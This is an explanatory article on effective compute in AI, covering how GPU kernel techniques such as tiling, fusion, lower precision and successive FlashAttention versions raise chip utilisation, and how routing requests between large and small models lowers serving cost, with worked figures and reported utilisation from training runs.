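# GPU kernel optimisation and model routing as sources of effective compute, compared with adding hardware

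## What is effective compute, and where do kernels and routing enter it?

Effective compute is the physical computation available to an AI developer, multiplied by how efficiently software turns it into results, relative to a fixed baseline. A developer can raise it by buying more or faster chips. It can also get more out of the chips it already owns, for instance by rewriting the low-level programs that run on them (kernels) or by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it (routing). If such a change doubles a data centre's useful output, it is in some sense equivalent to adding a second data centre. Kernels and routing act on different quantities, and the usual way of counting compute puts kernel gains in the wrong category and leaves out routing.

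Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many thousands of simple calculations at once. Their work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and their speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, used in many large training runs in 2024, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

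A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts the tokens in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question.

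A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, or several joined together, on a GPU or similar chip (it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel). A typical kernel multiplies two large matrices. Running a model means running a long sequence of kernels, and two kernels that compute the same thing can differ greatly in speed. A router picks which model a request goes to, or how much reasoning effort the request gets, before the answer begins. The simplest routers choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheaper one for requests that don't need the strong one.

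### Where the term comes from

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave "effective compute" its usual meaning. They wanted to measure progress in algorithms separately from growth in hardware, so they compared how much compute different networks needed to reach the same performance. Their baseline was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained newer networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and counted the FLOP each needed. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet.

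Hernandez and Brown then combined this result with the growth in training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, partly because chips improved and partly because developers spent more money on running more chips in parallel. Efficiency rose 25-fold over the same years, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold, which they plotted as a single curve with hardware, spending and algorithms as its components. This is an estimate of how much more compute developers would have needed to reach the results of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no better algorithms. They reasonably called it the most speculative part of their paper, since the 25 comes from one image task while the largest runs included systems that played Go and the video game Dota. They guessed that 25 is too low.

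That curve includes neither kernels nor routing. Hernandez and Brown looked at training because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about what those systems cost to run, so routing falls outside their measure. They counted FLOP because arithmetic, rather than memory or communication, had typically been the bottleneck in their research. They list better GPU kernels, higher utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic among the gains their figures omit. Calling a faster kernel extra effective compute therefore uses the term more broadly than they did.

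### Training as a product

The wider usage is easiest to see as a multiplication:

effective training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds × algorithmic efficiency

Without its last factor, this is a standard way to estimate how much computation a training run used. The European Commission (2025) gives it in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. In one worked example, training a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

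The number of chips and the number of seconds trade off, so twice the chips for half the time gives the same total. Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for what a chip could do if its arithmetic units were never idle. It depends on the number format, and Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit formats typically offer about twice the peak of 16-bit ones. Utilisation (model FLOP utilisation, or MFU) is the FLOP/s that the model needs at its measured speed, as a share of that peak. It falls short of 100%, usually by a lot, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Algorithmic efficiency, which Hernandez and Brown measured, is the reduction in FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability, from better architectures, training methods or data.

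Kernels mainly raise utilisation. The same inputs give the same outputs, up to rounding, but the chip spends less time idle. Effective compute is proportional to both utilisation and the number of chips, so a kernel rewrite that raises utilisation from 40% to 50% is equivalent to making the cluster one quarter larger. But utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 50% can at most double effective compute this way on a given chip and number format, whereas they can keep adding chips as long as they have the money and electricity.

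The factors that make up effective compute are not cleanly separable. A kernel written for 8-bit arithmetic raises the relevant peak throughput, so utilisation may fall as a percentage even while the training run goes faster. A kernel that makes a new architecture practical can improve algorithmic efficiency. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, splits efficiency into silicon, numerical, architectural and systems terms, and puts kernels, scheduling and utilisation together in the systems term. Lu concedes that the split is only a heuristic because the terms interact strongly.

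### Serving as a quotient

Model routing is not a factor in the training product, because each token in an ordinary training run passes through the one model being trained. Some discussions of training, including Lu's, use "routing" in a different sense, to describe how a small component of a mixture-of-experts model activates only some of the model's parameters for each token. This happens within a single model, and the savings count as algorithmic efficiency.

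A router between models does its work during inference, where the natural measure of output is answers that users can accept. The corresponding expression is:

acceptable answers per second = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ average FLOP per acceptable answer

Kernels act on the top line, as before. Routing acts on the bottom one, because it replaces some expensive answers with cheap ones.

Suppose a router chooses between a large model with 100 billion parameters and a small one with 10 billion. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a 500-token answer requires about 10^14 FLOP from the large model and 10^13 from the small one, excluding the compute for reading the question and running the router. If the router sends 60% of requests to the small model, the average falls to 4.6 × 10^13 FLOP per answer. Routing probably lowers quality a little, so suppose also that users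 accept 95% of answers when the large model handles every request and 92% under routing. The FLOP per accepted answer then falls from 1.05 × 10^14 to 5.0 × 10^13, and the same chips deliver 2.1 times as many accepted answers. A kernel that also raised utilisation by a fifth would bring the total to about 2.5 times.

This expression makes two simplifications that matter later. It counts a bad answer only as wasted computation, which is reasonable for a film recommendation but wrong for a drug dosage. It also assumes that both models run at the same utilisation. When they don't, chip-seconds per answer are a better denominator than FLOP.

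*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly defines effective compute for inference as physical compute times the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already perform. It applies this definition to automated AI research rather than a chatbot service, and measures output in researcher-equivalents. Tadepalli treats the range of tasks that AI can perform as a separate variable. In these terms, a router improves efficiency without changing that range.

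Training and inference are becoming harder to separate. Developers increasingly use models to generate training data, and Erben and colleagues note that newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate training data as training compute if the data is not publicly accessible. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A router that sent the easy samples to a model that uses less compute would, in principle, reduce training compute too.

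### An accounting trap

Analysts often divide AI progress into a part due to more compute and a part due to better algorithms. Published figures usually leave kernel gains out of the algorithmic part, although these gains ought to belong there because they come from better software.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the run performs about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Engineers then rewrite the kernels, raising utilisation to 45%. If the developer uses the gain to train a larger model or train on more data, the next run performs 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 100 days. Outside analysts will estimate that the run used 50% more compute and attribute any resulting improvement to scale, although the developer bought no more chips. If the developer instead trains the same model as before, the run finishes in 67 days. The FLOP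 count and algorithmic efficiency stay the same, and the gain shows up only as fewer chip-hours and a lower electricity bill.

A kernel gain can also be missing entirely from an estimate of training compute. Outsiders rarely know a developer's utilisation, so they assume a round figure, as the Commission does with its 50%. An estimate based on the number of chips, the duration and an assumed utilisation is the same before and after the kernel rewrite. The other common method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six (two FLOP for the forward pass through the model, four for the backward pass that calculates the adjustments). This method doesn't use hardware data, so it reflects a kernel gain only if the developer used the gain for a larger training run. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, and the Commission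 accepts an error of 30% either way, so a 20% kernel gain is smaller than both margins.

Some programs discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so they perform more operations than necessary. A raw count would include the extra work as additional compute. This is why MFU includes only the FLOP that the model requires, and why the Commission lets developers leave recomputation out.

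Lu's solution is to define compute once, as the work that a plain version of the model would require (dense, and in one number format throughout), and to count every engineering improvement as delivering more of that work per joule. Lu offers an interpretation and no new measurements, but the accounting is sound. A calculation that starts from chips and their peak speed therefore has to include kernel gains through utilisation. A published FLOP figure based on measured utilisation already includes those gains, so multiplying it by a kernel speed-up counts them twice.

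Measured progress can depend heavily on the choice of unit, as an example in Hernandez and Brown shows. They found that the FLOP needed to train a model to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, fell tenfold over about four years. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of 184 in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP count captures only better algorithms, while the dollar figure also includes faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation.

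### The choice of baseline

Effective compute is always a ratio, and its value depends on what is in the denominator. For example, training a model equal to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would take less compute today. Measured in GPU-hours, the saving includes gains from faster chips and better kernels, but measured in FLOP it includes neither. The saving also depends on the test used to judge whether the models are equal. A developer that added a lot of computer code to its training data would find a larger saving on a programming test than on a general knowledge test. Both figures would be correct, but neither would be the only measure of the efficiency gain.

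Even when the task and the unit are settled, small decisions about the old system can change the measured gain a lot. The original AlexNet run had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold efficiency gain would have been 30-fold.

Scale matters even more. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a training budget of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because the advantage grows with the size of the run, no single number describes the Transformer's contribution. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the paper behind those experiments, extrapolates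 to a total gain of 3,360 times relative to an LSTM, while earlier work put progress over the same period at 22,000 times. The total is less trustworthy than the growth with scale, because it is extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

The ratio is not meaningful when the old method could not have reached the new result with any realistic amount of compute. The calculated gain is then enormous, and Hernandez and Brown advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead. For distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model, the ratio depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's training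 compute. That is about a thirtyfold gain if the teacher's training is excluded and no gain if it is included.

The baseline for a kernel is the code it replaces, so a speed-up over a careless first draft is little evidence of a speed-up over the chip maker's own library. The usual baseline for a router is a service that sends every request to the strong model. A company that already uses the cheap model for half its traffic has less to gain from a router than such a service would.

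## How does a better kernel get more work out of the same chip?

A chip's arithmetic units are idle mostly because the numbers they need have not arrived from memory, so kernel engineers put much of their effort into moving data less often, or moving it while the chip calculates something else.

### Memory levels and the cost of moving data

An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each of which works on its own piece of a problem. Every SM contains tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices, and slower units for everything else. The chip also has several levels of memory, which get smaller and faster the closer they are to the units that do the arithmetic. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lists these levels. Main memory holds 80 GB and delivers 3.35 TB/s. A 50 MB cache shared by the whole chip delivers about 12 TB/s. Each SM has 228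 KB of "shared memory", which the kernel's own code fills and empties, and which delivers about 31 TB/s across all SMs. The registers, 256 KB per SM, are closest to the arithmetic units and hold the numbers in immediate use.

The tensor cores can use data far faster than main memory can supply it. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) for the H100 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, this figure is "with sparsity", so it applies only to matrices with zeros in a suitable pattern. Ordinary matrices get half of it, about 989 TFLOP/s. Main memory supplies 3.35 TB/s, so the tensor cores could perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes one byte to arrive. A kernel that loads a two-byte number and uses it for one multiplication and one addition therefore leaves them idle more than 99% of the time.

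### The roofline

The roofline is a formula for the highest speed a kernel can reach. It needs the kernel's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of FLOP it performs per byte it moves to or from main memory:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On an H100 in BF16, the two terms are equal at 295 FLOP per byte. Memory limits kernels below that ratio ("memory-bound"), and arithmetic limits kernels above it ("compute-bound").

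Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³ FLOP, or 137 billion, because each of the 16.8 million entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 MB. The intensity is 1,365 FLOP per byte, well above the 295 at which arithmetic and data movement take equal time. At full speed the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the data movement only 30, so a good kernel can get close to the chip's peak.

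When a model generates text for a single user, by contrast, it produces one token at a time, and for each token it multiplies its matrices of parameters by a single vector. Every parameter takes up two bytes and contributes one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. The roofline is then 3.35 TFLOP/s, so even an excellent kernel can reach only about 0.3% of peak. For a model with 10 billion parameters, reading all 20 GB of them takes 6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.02 milliseconds. If the model reads its parameters once per token, no kernel can make it generate more than about 170 tokens per second on one H100.

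Batching raises this ceiling. If the serving software collects requests from many users and processes them together, the chip loads each parameter once and applies it to every user's vector. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensity of a 16-bit matrix product as MNK ÷ (MK + NK + MN), where one matrix is M × K and the other K × N. Here M and K are both 4,096 and N is the number of users:

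| Users in the batch | FLOP per byte | Ceiling, as a share of peak | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 10.0 µs |
| 64 | 62 | 21% | 10.3 µs |
| 256 | 228 | 77% | 11.3 µs |
| 1,024 | 683 | 100% | 34.7 µs |

Serving 64 users in one batch takes 3% longer than serving one. Above about 345 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and time grows in proportion to the number of requests. Faster chips need larger batches to reach that limit. In NVIDIA's example, which uses an 8192 × 8192 matrix, a batch of 128 has an arithmetic intensity of 124 operations per byte. That is slightly below the older V100's threshold of 139 and far below the H100's 295.

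However, with batching, requests may have to wait for others to arrive. Batching also does little to make attention, the part of the model that looks back over earlier text, more efficient, because each user's conversation has its own stored data and the chip has to read all of it.

### Techniques that leave the result unchanged

The roofline assumes that a kernel moves each input from main memory only once, but a poorly written kernel moves the same inputs many times. If the kernel fetched a row and a column from main memory separately for every entry in the 4096 × 4096 product, it would move 275 GB instead of 100 MB. This would take 82 milliseconds, almost 600 times as long as the arithmetic.

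Tiling avoids most of this traffic. The kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a thread block, a group of threads that run on one SM. The block loads a narrow strip of each input matrix into shared memory, multiplies the strips, adds the products to running totals for its tile, and repeats with the next pair. With a 256 × 128 tile, the block uses each number from one matrix for 128 output entries and each number from the other for 256, so it performs 85 FLOP per byte loaded into the SM.

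An intensity of 85 FLOP per byte would still be too low if all the data came from main memory. But neighbouring tiles need the same strips, so many repeated loads can come from the 50 MB cache. At the cache's 12 TB/s, a 256 × 128 tile supports about 1,020 TFLOP/s, just above the chip's peak, while a 128 × 128 tile supports only about 770. This rough calculation agrees with NVIDIA's ranking of tile sizes, in which 256 × 128 is the most efficient and 64 × 64 the least.

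A good kernel can run hundreds of times faster than a simple one on the same chip. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Dakkak, Liu and Wang, 2025) starts with a four-line kernel on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. That kernel ran at 0.3% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own matrix library. Using the chip's hardware features made it more than 50 times faster, which works out to still only about 15% of cuBLAS's speed.

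Fusion joins several operations into one kernel. Suppose a model scales 100 million BF16 numbers, adds a constant to each and then sets the negative ones to zero. If three separate kernels do this, each reads 200 MB from memory and writes 200 MB back, which takes 0.36 milliseconds in total on an H100. A fused kernel reads each number once, performs all three steps in registers and writes the result, which takes 0.12 milliseconds. Compilers can fuse simple operations automatically. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) notes that fusion helps less in training, because the program still has to write out intermediate results for the backward pass.

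The roofline also assumes that data movement and arithmetic happen at the same time. If the matrix product above loaded all its data before it began calculating, it would take 30 + 139 = 169 microseconds instead of 139. Overlapping loading and calculation can at most halve the running time, and only when both take equally long. The H100 has separate hardware for copying data and for multiplying matrices, and both can run in the background. A kernel can therefore assign some warps (groups of 32 threads) to load data into a circular buffer while others calculate with the data that has already arrived. This is called warp specialisation.

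Starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, typically a few microseconds. That is little next to a 139-microsecond matrix product, but it could add a large fraction to the 10-microsecond operations in single-user generation, and a model runs hundreds of those per token. Fusion reduces the number of launches. A program can also record a sequence of launches once and then submit it as a unit. Larger launches help too. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix products reach higher throughput as their dot products get longer, because each tile's set-up and tear-down then takes a smaller share of the time.

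Tiling, fusion, overlap and fewer launches do not change the mathematics. The last digits of the result may change, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A developer can normally adopt such a kernel without testing whether it makes the model worse.

### Lower precision

Storing numbers in fewer bits changes the result, but it eases both roofline limits, since halving the bits halves the bytes to move and typically doubles the peak compute rate. The H100 reaches about 1,979 TFLOP/s on ordinary matrices in 8-bit formats. NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* documentation lists Blackwell's tensor cores at twice the H100 generation's 8-bit rate in 8-bit formats and four times that rate in 4-bit formats. For a single user, the saving in bytes matters most. Reading the 10-billion-parameter model takes 6 milliseconds at 16 bits, 3 at 8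 bits and 1.5 at 4 bits, even if the chip converts the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying them.

A 4-bit format has only 16 possible codes. If one number in a matrix is much larger than the rest, a single scale factor large enough to represent it leaves the small ones almost indistinguishable. The usual remedy is block scaling, described in Triton's *Blocked-Scaled Matrix Multiplication* tutorial. The program divides the matrix into equal blocks and stores a separate scale factor for each, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. However, the chip must also move and apply these scale factors. *FlashAttention-3* combines block scaling with a transformation that spreads outliers across many entries, and Shah and colleagues measured 2.6 times less numerical error than with a simpler 8-bit method. *MpFA* (2026) goes further on Blackwell by using 4-bit numbers for one of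 attention's two matrix products and 8-bit numbers for the other.

Numerical error per operation is weak evidence about the quality of a model's answers, so a developer has to test the model itself at lower precision. A speed-up that comes partly from reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 is also not comparable with one at constant precision.

### FlashAttention step by step

FlashAttention is the best-known example of these techniques working together. It computes attention, which lets a language model relate each token to the others in a text. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of d numbers (often 64 or 128). The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by √d. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The token's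 output is the weighted average of all the values.

A text of N tokens has N² scores. At 32,768 tokens that is about a billion scores, or 2 GB in BF16, and each of a model's many attention heads needs its own set. The standard implementation computes the scores and writes them to main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to average the values. The matrix products are easy to tile. Softmax is harder to tile because each weight depends on the sum over its entire row, so it seems to require all the row's scores before any output can be computed.

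Dao and colleagues solved this with a running softmax, a technique from earlier work that corrects its partial answer as new scores come in. In the order of steps that Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, later adopted, one thread block does the following:

1. It loads a block of queries into shared memory. For each query it sets a running maximum to minus infinity, and a running sum and running output to zero.
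2. It loads the next block of keys and values.
3. It multiplies the queries by the keys, which gives a small block of scores that never goes to main memory.
4. If a query's new scores include one above its running maximum, the kernel updates the maximum and multiplies the old sum and output by e^(old maximum − new maximum).
5. It subtracts the maximum from each new score and exponentiates. It adds the results to the running sum, and adds the values, weighted by those results, to the running output.
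6. After the last block of keys, it divides the output by the sum and writes the answer to main memory.

Subtracting the maximum prevents overflow, since e^89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. It doesn't change the weights, because it scales every exponential and their sum by the same factor.

Consider a single query with four keys, whose scores are 1, 3, 5 and 2, and whose values are the plain numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The kernel handles them two at a time:

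| | Running maximum | Running sum | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After scores 1 and 3 | 3 | 1.135 | 21.35 |
| After scores 5 and 2 | 5 | 1.203 | 34.88 |

In the top row, the exponentials are e^(1−3) = 0.135 and e^(3−3) = 1, so the sum is 1.135 and the output is 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35. The next block raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies both totals by e^(3−5) = 0.135, which reduces the sum to 0.154 and the output to 2.89. The new exponentials, 1 and 0.050, bring the sum to 1.203 and the output to 2.89 + 30 + 1.99 = 34.88. Dividing the output by the sum gives 28.98, exactly what ordinary softmax gives with all four scores at once.

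Dao and colleagues measured the effect on an A100, the H100's predecessor, using the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens. Memory traffic for the forward and backward passes fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The kernel ran 5.7 times faster despite doing 13% more FLOP. The extra FLOP came from the backward pass, which recalculates the scores instead of reading them from memory. Many earlier methods for speeding up attention approximated the result to save FLOP, but they often ran no faster because their designers ignored memory traffic.

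There is little left to gain from further reducing accesses to main memory. For sequence length N and head dimension d, standard attention makes on the order of Nd + N² accesses, and FlashAttention makes on the order of N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact attention method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. Later versions of FlashAttention had to increase speed in other ways.

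### From the A100 to Blackwell

*FlashAttention-2* reduced the arithmetic that doesn't use the tensor cores. An A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s of 16-bit matrix multiplication but only 19.5 of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so each FLOP outside a matrix product takes 16 times as long. Dao therefore postponed the division by the running sum until the end, as in step 6. He also divided long texts among more SMs, because the original kernel left many of them idle when a batch contained few texts. Finally, he reduced the exchange of data between warps.

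By the time of the H100, the exponentials in softmax had become a significant part of attention's running time. With a head dimension of 128, each score needs 512 FLOP of matrix multiplication and one exponential. Each SM on an H100 can perform 4,096 FLOP of matrix multiplication per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products. *FlashAttention-3* overlaps the two by alternating between two groups of warps, so that one group computes its softmax while the other uses the tensor cores. In one test by Shah and colleagues, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s.

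NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, has twice the matrix speed per SM of the previous generation but computes the same number of exponentials per cycle. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that matrix multiplication and exponentials now take equally long, at 1,024 cycles each for a 128 × 128 tile. Its kernel overlaps the work more finely. According to *AVO* (2026), a paper on AI-run kernel search, some of the kernel's warps move data, others compute softmax, and a separate group rescales the running output.

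*FlashAttention-4* also speeds up the exponentials by computing 10–25% of them on the chip's general-purpose units, using a polynomial approximation. The approximation's maximum error is roughly 0.009%, about 600 times that of the dedicated hardware, but rounding to BF16 afterwards introduces errors of up to 0.4%, so the difference almost disappears. The kernel also skips step 4 unless the maximum has risen enough to require rescaling by more than a factor of 256. In the numerical example, it would keep 3 as its reference and the totals would be 8.892 and 257.74. Dividing the second by the first still gives 28.98.

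In the backward pass, the bottleneck is instead shared-memory traffic. For the same tile size, Zadouri and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication takes 2,560 cycles and shared-memory traffic takes 3,328. Pairing thread blocks so that each loads only half of one input reduces the traffic to 2,688 cycles. The basic roofline model would not show this limit because it includes only one memory bandwidth.

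| Version | Chip | Speed-up and baseline | Best speed, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlashAttention* (2022) | A100 | 2–4× over optimised standard attention | about 50% of peak |
| *FlashAttention-2* (2023) | A100 | about 2× over *FlashAttention* | 73% of peak |
| *FlashAttention-3* (2024) | H100 | 1.5–2.0× over *FlashAttention-2* | 740 TFLOP/s (75%) |
| *FlashAttention-4* (2026) | B200 | 1.1–1.3× over cuDNN 9.13, 2.1–2.7× over Triton | 1,613 TFLOP/s (71%) |

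In the conference version of *FlashAttention-3*, Shah and colleagues raised their best 16-bit result to 840 TFLOP/s, or 85% of the chip's peak, and reached 1,300 TFLOP/s in 8-bit. These figures are for attention alone, and the best speeds all come from favourable problem sizes.

*FlashAttention-4* is compared with cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library of neural-network kernels, and Triton, a language that makes kernels easier to write but usually slower. Its lead over Triton is much larger than its lead over cuDNN. Zadouri and colleagues worked with the cuDNN team to add the paper's techniques to the library, and newer versions of cuDNN perform about as well as *FlashAttention-4*.

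*FlashAttention-4* is the newest numbered version, but a kernel based on its design is already faster. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed reference where possible, which removes the corrections in step 4. On a B200, the new kernel is 7.3% faster than *FlashAttention-4* on average over 24 cases. It is written in an extension of Triton, so Triton's large deficit in the table was not permanent.

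Multiplying the speed-ups in the table would not give a valid total, because they come from three chips and much of the later work recovered speed that would otherwise have been lost in moving to a new chip. *FlashAttention-2* reached up to 73% of peak on the A100 but only 35% on the H100, and *FlashAttention-3* does not run on the B200 at all. A new chip raises peak FLOP/s, but old kernels use a smaller share of it. New hardware therefore requires some kernel engineering. Chip makers can also remove the problem that a kernel was written to solve. The newer B300, for example, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200.

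### Why the size of the input matters

A kernel can be fast at one matrix size and slow at the next because tiles and SMs come in whole numbers. With 128 × 128 tiles, a 256 × 256 output needs four tiles. Adding one row requires two more tiles, which are nearly empty, but the chip processes them as if they were full. By NVIDIA's count, it then performs 1.5 times as many operations for 0.39% more useful work.

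The number of SMs causes a similar jump. An A100 has 108 SMs, and each handles one 256 × 128 tile at a time. NVIDIA tested a matrix product with a 2,304 × 1,536 output, which makes exactly 108 tiles, so all the SMs finished together. Widening the output from 1,536 to 1,544 columns increased the work by half a per cent but added nine tiles. These had to run in a second round that left 99 SMs idle, and the running time roughly doubled.

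NVIDIA forced the kernel to use one tile size in that test. Normally cuBLAS chooses among several, which makes the jumps smaller but involves a trade-off between the efficiency of each tile and the number of SMs in use. When the batch of 128 users from earlier is multiplied by a 4096 × 4096 matrix on an H100, the efficient 256 × 128 tiles would occupy only 16 of the 132 SMs. Tiles of 64 × 64 would occupy 128, but each loads more data per arithmetic operation. The library can also split the long dot products between SMs, which requires an extra step to add up the parts. It picks an option by rule of thumb, while some software frameworks time all the options before training starts and keep the fastest.

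The alignment of data in memory also affects a chip's efficiency. For 16-bit numbers, tensor cores work most efficiently when the matrix dimensions are multiples of 8, or of 64 on an A100. Model designers can choose convenient dimensions for their parameters, but other dimensions depend on how long users' questions are and how many users arrive at once.

In attention, the amount of work also varies within a single input. Language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens near the end of a text require many more scores than those near the start. If the longest pieces of work start last, most SMs finish early and sit idle. *FlashAttention-4* starts the longest pieces first, and Zadouri and colleagues measured a gain of 4–8% from this on an H200 with ordinary multi-head attention.

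An average speed-up can hide such differences. The 7.3% that Stashuk and colleagues report combines a 13.0% gain in the non-causal forward pass and a 1.5% loss in the causal forward pass. In the backward pass, causal attention ran 8.0% faster. On these figures, a developer training a language model would benefit from the new kernel, while one that only processes users' prompts would do slightly better with *FlashAttention-4*.

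## How much of a chip's capacity goes unused, and how much could be recovered?

The best attention kernels reach 70–85% of a chip's peak, but whole training runs usually manage between 20% and 55%. The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation, which for a training run is:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (time × peak FLOP/s)

The peak here is the combined peak of all the chips. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and the formula counts only its active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes one such model. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, so training it takes 140 billion FLOP per token rather than 3 trillion.

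Meta's Llama 3 405B illustrates how utilisation affects training time and the number of chips needed. Meta trained this 2024 model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100s. Every parameter is active, so training requires 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster's 16-bit peak is 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the run would take 27 days at full utilisation, 68 days at 40% and 45 days at 60%. A developer who raised utilisation from 40% to 60% could also keep the 68-day schedule and use 10,900 chips instead of 16,384.

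Meta's utilisation was near the lower of those two figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 43% for training on 8,192 chips and 38% for a later stage that used 16,384 chips and much longer texts.

### Reported utilisation

Few developers publish their utilisation, and those that do probably publish their better results. The table's first three entries are NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software (tested on a single chip), Google's PaLM language model and ByteDance's MegaScale training system. The Llama 4 figure is for Behemoth, the largest model, and comes from the 390 TFLOP/s per GPU in Meta's announcement, which the forum commentator Nesov quotes. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from a benchmark of that model in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on a newer version of NVIDIA's software, rather than from DeepSeek's own training run.

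| Run | Year | Chips | Precision | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 16-bit | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 A100-generation GPUs | 16-bit | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 8,192 H100s | 16-bit | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B, long texts | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 38% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 8-bit | 39% |
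| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 2026 | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 37% |
| Beam | 2026 | B300s | measured against 16-bit peak | 21% |

Utilisation in the 8-bit runs can be measured against either the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak. An H100 performs 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate, so Behemoth's 390 TFLOP/s is 39% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the 8-bit peak. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark ran at 368 TFLOP/s, which is 37% or 19%. The gap is wider on newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the B300 at 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in 8-bit formats and 13,500 in 4-bit ones, so Beam's 21% of the BF16 peak would be 3.5% of the 4-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports 4-bit training runs as a share of the BF16 peak, a scale on which a 4-bit run could exceed 100%. It explains that this measures effective throughput and does not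 show how busy the 4-bit circuits are.

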